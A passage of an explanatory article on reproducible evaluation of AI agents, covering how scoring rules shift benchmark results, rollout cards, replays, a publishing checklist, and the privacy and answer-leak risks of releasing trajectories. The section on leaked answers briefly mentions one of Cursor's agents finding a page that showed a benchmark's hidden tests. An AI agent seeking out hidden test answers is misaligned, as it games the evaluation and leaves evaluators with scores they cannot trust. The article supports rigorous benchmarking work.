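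The team's second experiment isolates the effect better. It took published outputs and changed only the rule for scoring them:

| Benchmark | Change in the rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | How the software runs and reads the answers | 0.6 points |
| GPQA | How the software extracts the answers | 1.0 point |
| SWE-bench Verified | Missing solutions count as failures or are left out | The gap of 15.6 points between two agents shrinks to 13.3 |
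| BrowseComp | Rules or a judging model | 4.2 points |
| τ-bench | Final database or sequence of tool calls | 16.9 points, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet change places |
| MLE-Bench | Better than the median entry or a gold medal | 34.2% becomes 13.3% |

On SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent submitted no solution for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for four. Leaving these tasks out of the scoring therefore helps SWE-agent more. Whether that is fair depends on why the solutions are missing, which readers can't tell from the scores.

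The largest change, 20.9 points on MLE-Bench, is the least surprising, because beating the median entry in a data-science competition and winning a gold medal are different achievements, and a reader who knows the rule won't confuse them. The result on τ-bench is more troubling because both rules are meant to measure whether the agent completed the task. Scores on the short-answer benchmarks hardly changed, which suggests that the choice of rule matters more when the output is a long series of actions.

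### What a rollout card contains

A rollout card is a package of files published together with a score. It has four parts:

- *The episodes.* For each one, the card stores the task, the environment, the agent's messages and tool calls, the results, any files it produced, the timing and the final status. Crashed and cancelled episodes stay in the record.
- *The reporting rules.* The card names each grader and each way of combining results, with its version and settings.
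- *The omissions.* For every score, a list called a drops manifest states which data the rule read, which episodes it excluded and what information is lost as a result.
- *The terms of release.* The card states whether the record is complete, redacted, restricted to approved users or reduced to summaries.

In the example with 100 episodes, the card would contain all 100, along with the rule that produced 60% or 66.7%. Readers could also calculate the score under the other rule. The central logs only allow additions, so a correction appears as a new entry and the old one remains.

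Researchers can also use a full record to answer questions that its makers did not ask. Published success rates do not show token use, but Masters and colleagues calculated from one public set of multi-agent episodes that failed episodes used a median of 78,523 tokens and successful ones 11,586.

Storage is rarely an obstacle. The team's card for 1,980 τ-bench episodes is 180 MB, about 91 KB per episode, although a card with very detailed logs needs 4 MB per episode. The team acknowledges a more serious limit, which is that cards, like other forms of disclosure, don't prevent selective reporting.

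### Version records and replays in AgentLab

AgentLab creates part of such a record automatically. It stores the date, the software versions and the exact revision of the code with each study. It also has a shared journal of results and a leaderboard with a column for reproductions, which shows the range of scores other people obtained next to the original score.

AgentLab's replay agent helps to explain a difference once somebody has found one. Because it repeats the recorded actions of an old episode, the model's randomness plays no part. The point at which the old and new prompts first differ is informative:

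- If the first prompt differs, the starting state or the scaffold's description of the page has changed. The shop may now list the case at $16 instead of $14.
- If the prompts match until the agent clicks "add to basket", the site's response to the click has changed.
- If all the prompts match but the verdict differs, the grader is the likely cause.

Once a replay differs from the recorded run, comparing the two quickly loses its value. A recorded click on element 169 may hit a different button if a banner has been added to the page. The evaluator also can't use a replay to detect a change in the model, because the model doesn't choose the actions. Detecting such a change requires running the agent again.

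### What to publish

The table below lists the minimum that another evaluator needs to reproduce a result. The last column applies this list to a published result from Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues, whose agent scored 36.2% on WebArena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Its entries refer to the paper's main text.

| Publish | Detail needed | The 36.2% result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Website images, accounts, logins | WebArena's standard sites; no image versions |
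| Reset method | What is restored, and how often | Reset between agents; effects between tasks unknown |
| Scaffold version | Code revision, prompts, tools | Named agent and settings; no version number |
| Model version and settings | Dated version, provider, temperature, effort | Version of 22 October 2024, through OpenRouter; no temperature |
| Machine limits | Memory, time, steps | 30 steps; hardware left to an appendix |
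| Dates | First and last episode | Not given |
| Run count | Runs, and the spread between them | One episode per task; standard error of 1.7 points |
| Exclusions | Dropped, repeated and broken episodes, by agent | Up to three relaunches after errors; no counts |
| Trajectories | All episodes, with verdicts and grader version | Full traces released |

This result is well documented by the field's standards, and the study was meant to make web-agent research more reproducible, but some open questions still affect how to read it. GPT-4o scored 31.4% in the same study, 4.8 points less than Claude, a difference of about 39 of the 812 tasks. Claude was run through OpenRouter and GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure, so one model may have been interrupted more than the other. The main text doesn't give the number of relaunches and remaining errors for each model, so readers can't tell from it whether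 interruptions contributed to the gap.

The grader is a second source of uncertainty. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* found that 21.7% of the failures on WebArena had been wrongly rejected. If the same rate applied here, about 112 of Claude's 518 failures would have been successes. GPT-4o would have gained too, but the two scores don't show whether it would have gained more or less than Claude.

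A reader may be able to answer both questions from the released traces by counting the errors, comparing the two models task by task and reviewing a sample of the failures, without paying for a new run. If the evaluator can publish only one thing besides the score, it should therefore be the trajectories, including every failed episode.

### Privacy and leaked answers

Trajectories can contain personal data and access keys that nobody should publish. Screenshots of live websites or real accounts may show names, addresses and messages. Network recordings are riskier because they include request headers, which often carry the keys that keep a user logged in. A self-hosted site with invented customers has little private data to protect, but the evaluator should still search the files for the keys that the scaffold uses to call the model.

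Removing sensitive material makes the record less useful. When *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* withheld the screenshots from two judging models, one found 8 wrongly rejected successes instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. Blacking out names in a screenshot is therefore better than deleting the whole image, if the evaluator has time.

Published trajectories can also spoil the benchmark, because a successful episode shows the answer and how to reach it. Developers may train on it, knowingly or not, and an agent with web access may find it, just as one of Cursor's agents found a page that showed the hidden tests. This is a strong reason to withhold trajectories for private tasks. Withholding trajectories for WebArena Verified would protect very little, because its reference answers are already public.

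Restricted access is a compromise that can prevent audits. Masters and colleagues could not audit two data sets because access required approval. For private tasks, an evaluator can publish the pass, fail or error verdict for every episode under neutral task numbers, together with the exclusions and a checksum of the withheld files. An independent reviewer can then examine the trajectories and use the checksum to confirm that they are the originals. Once those tasks are retired, the answers no longer need protection, and the evaluator can release the withheld files after removing personal data.
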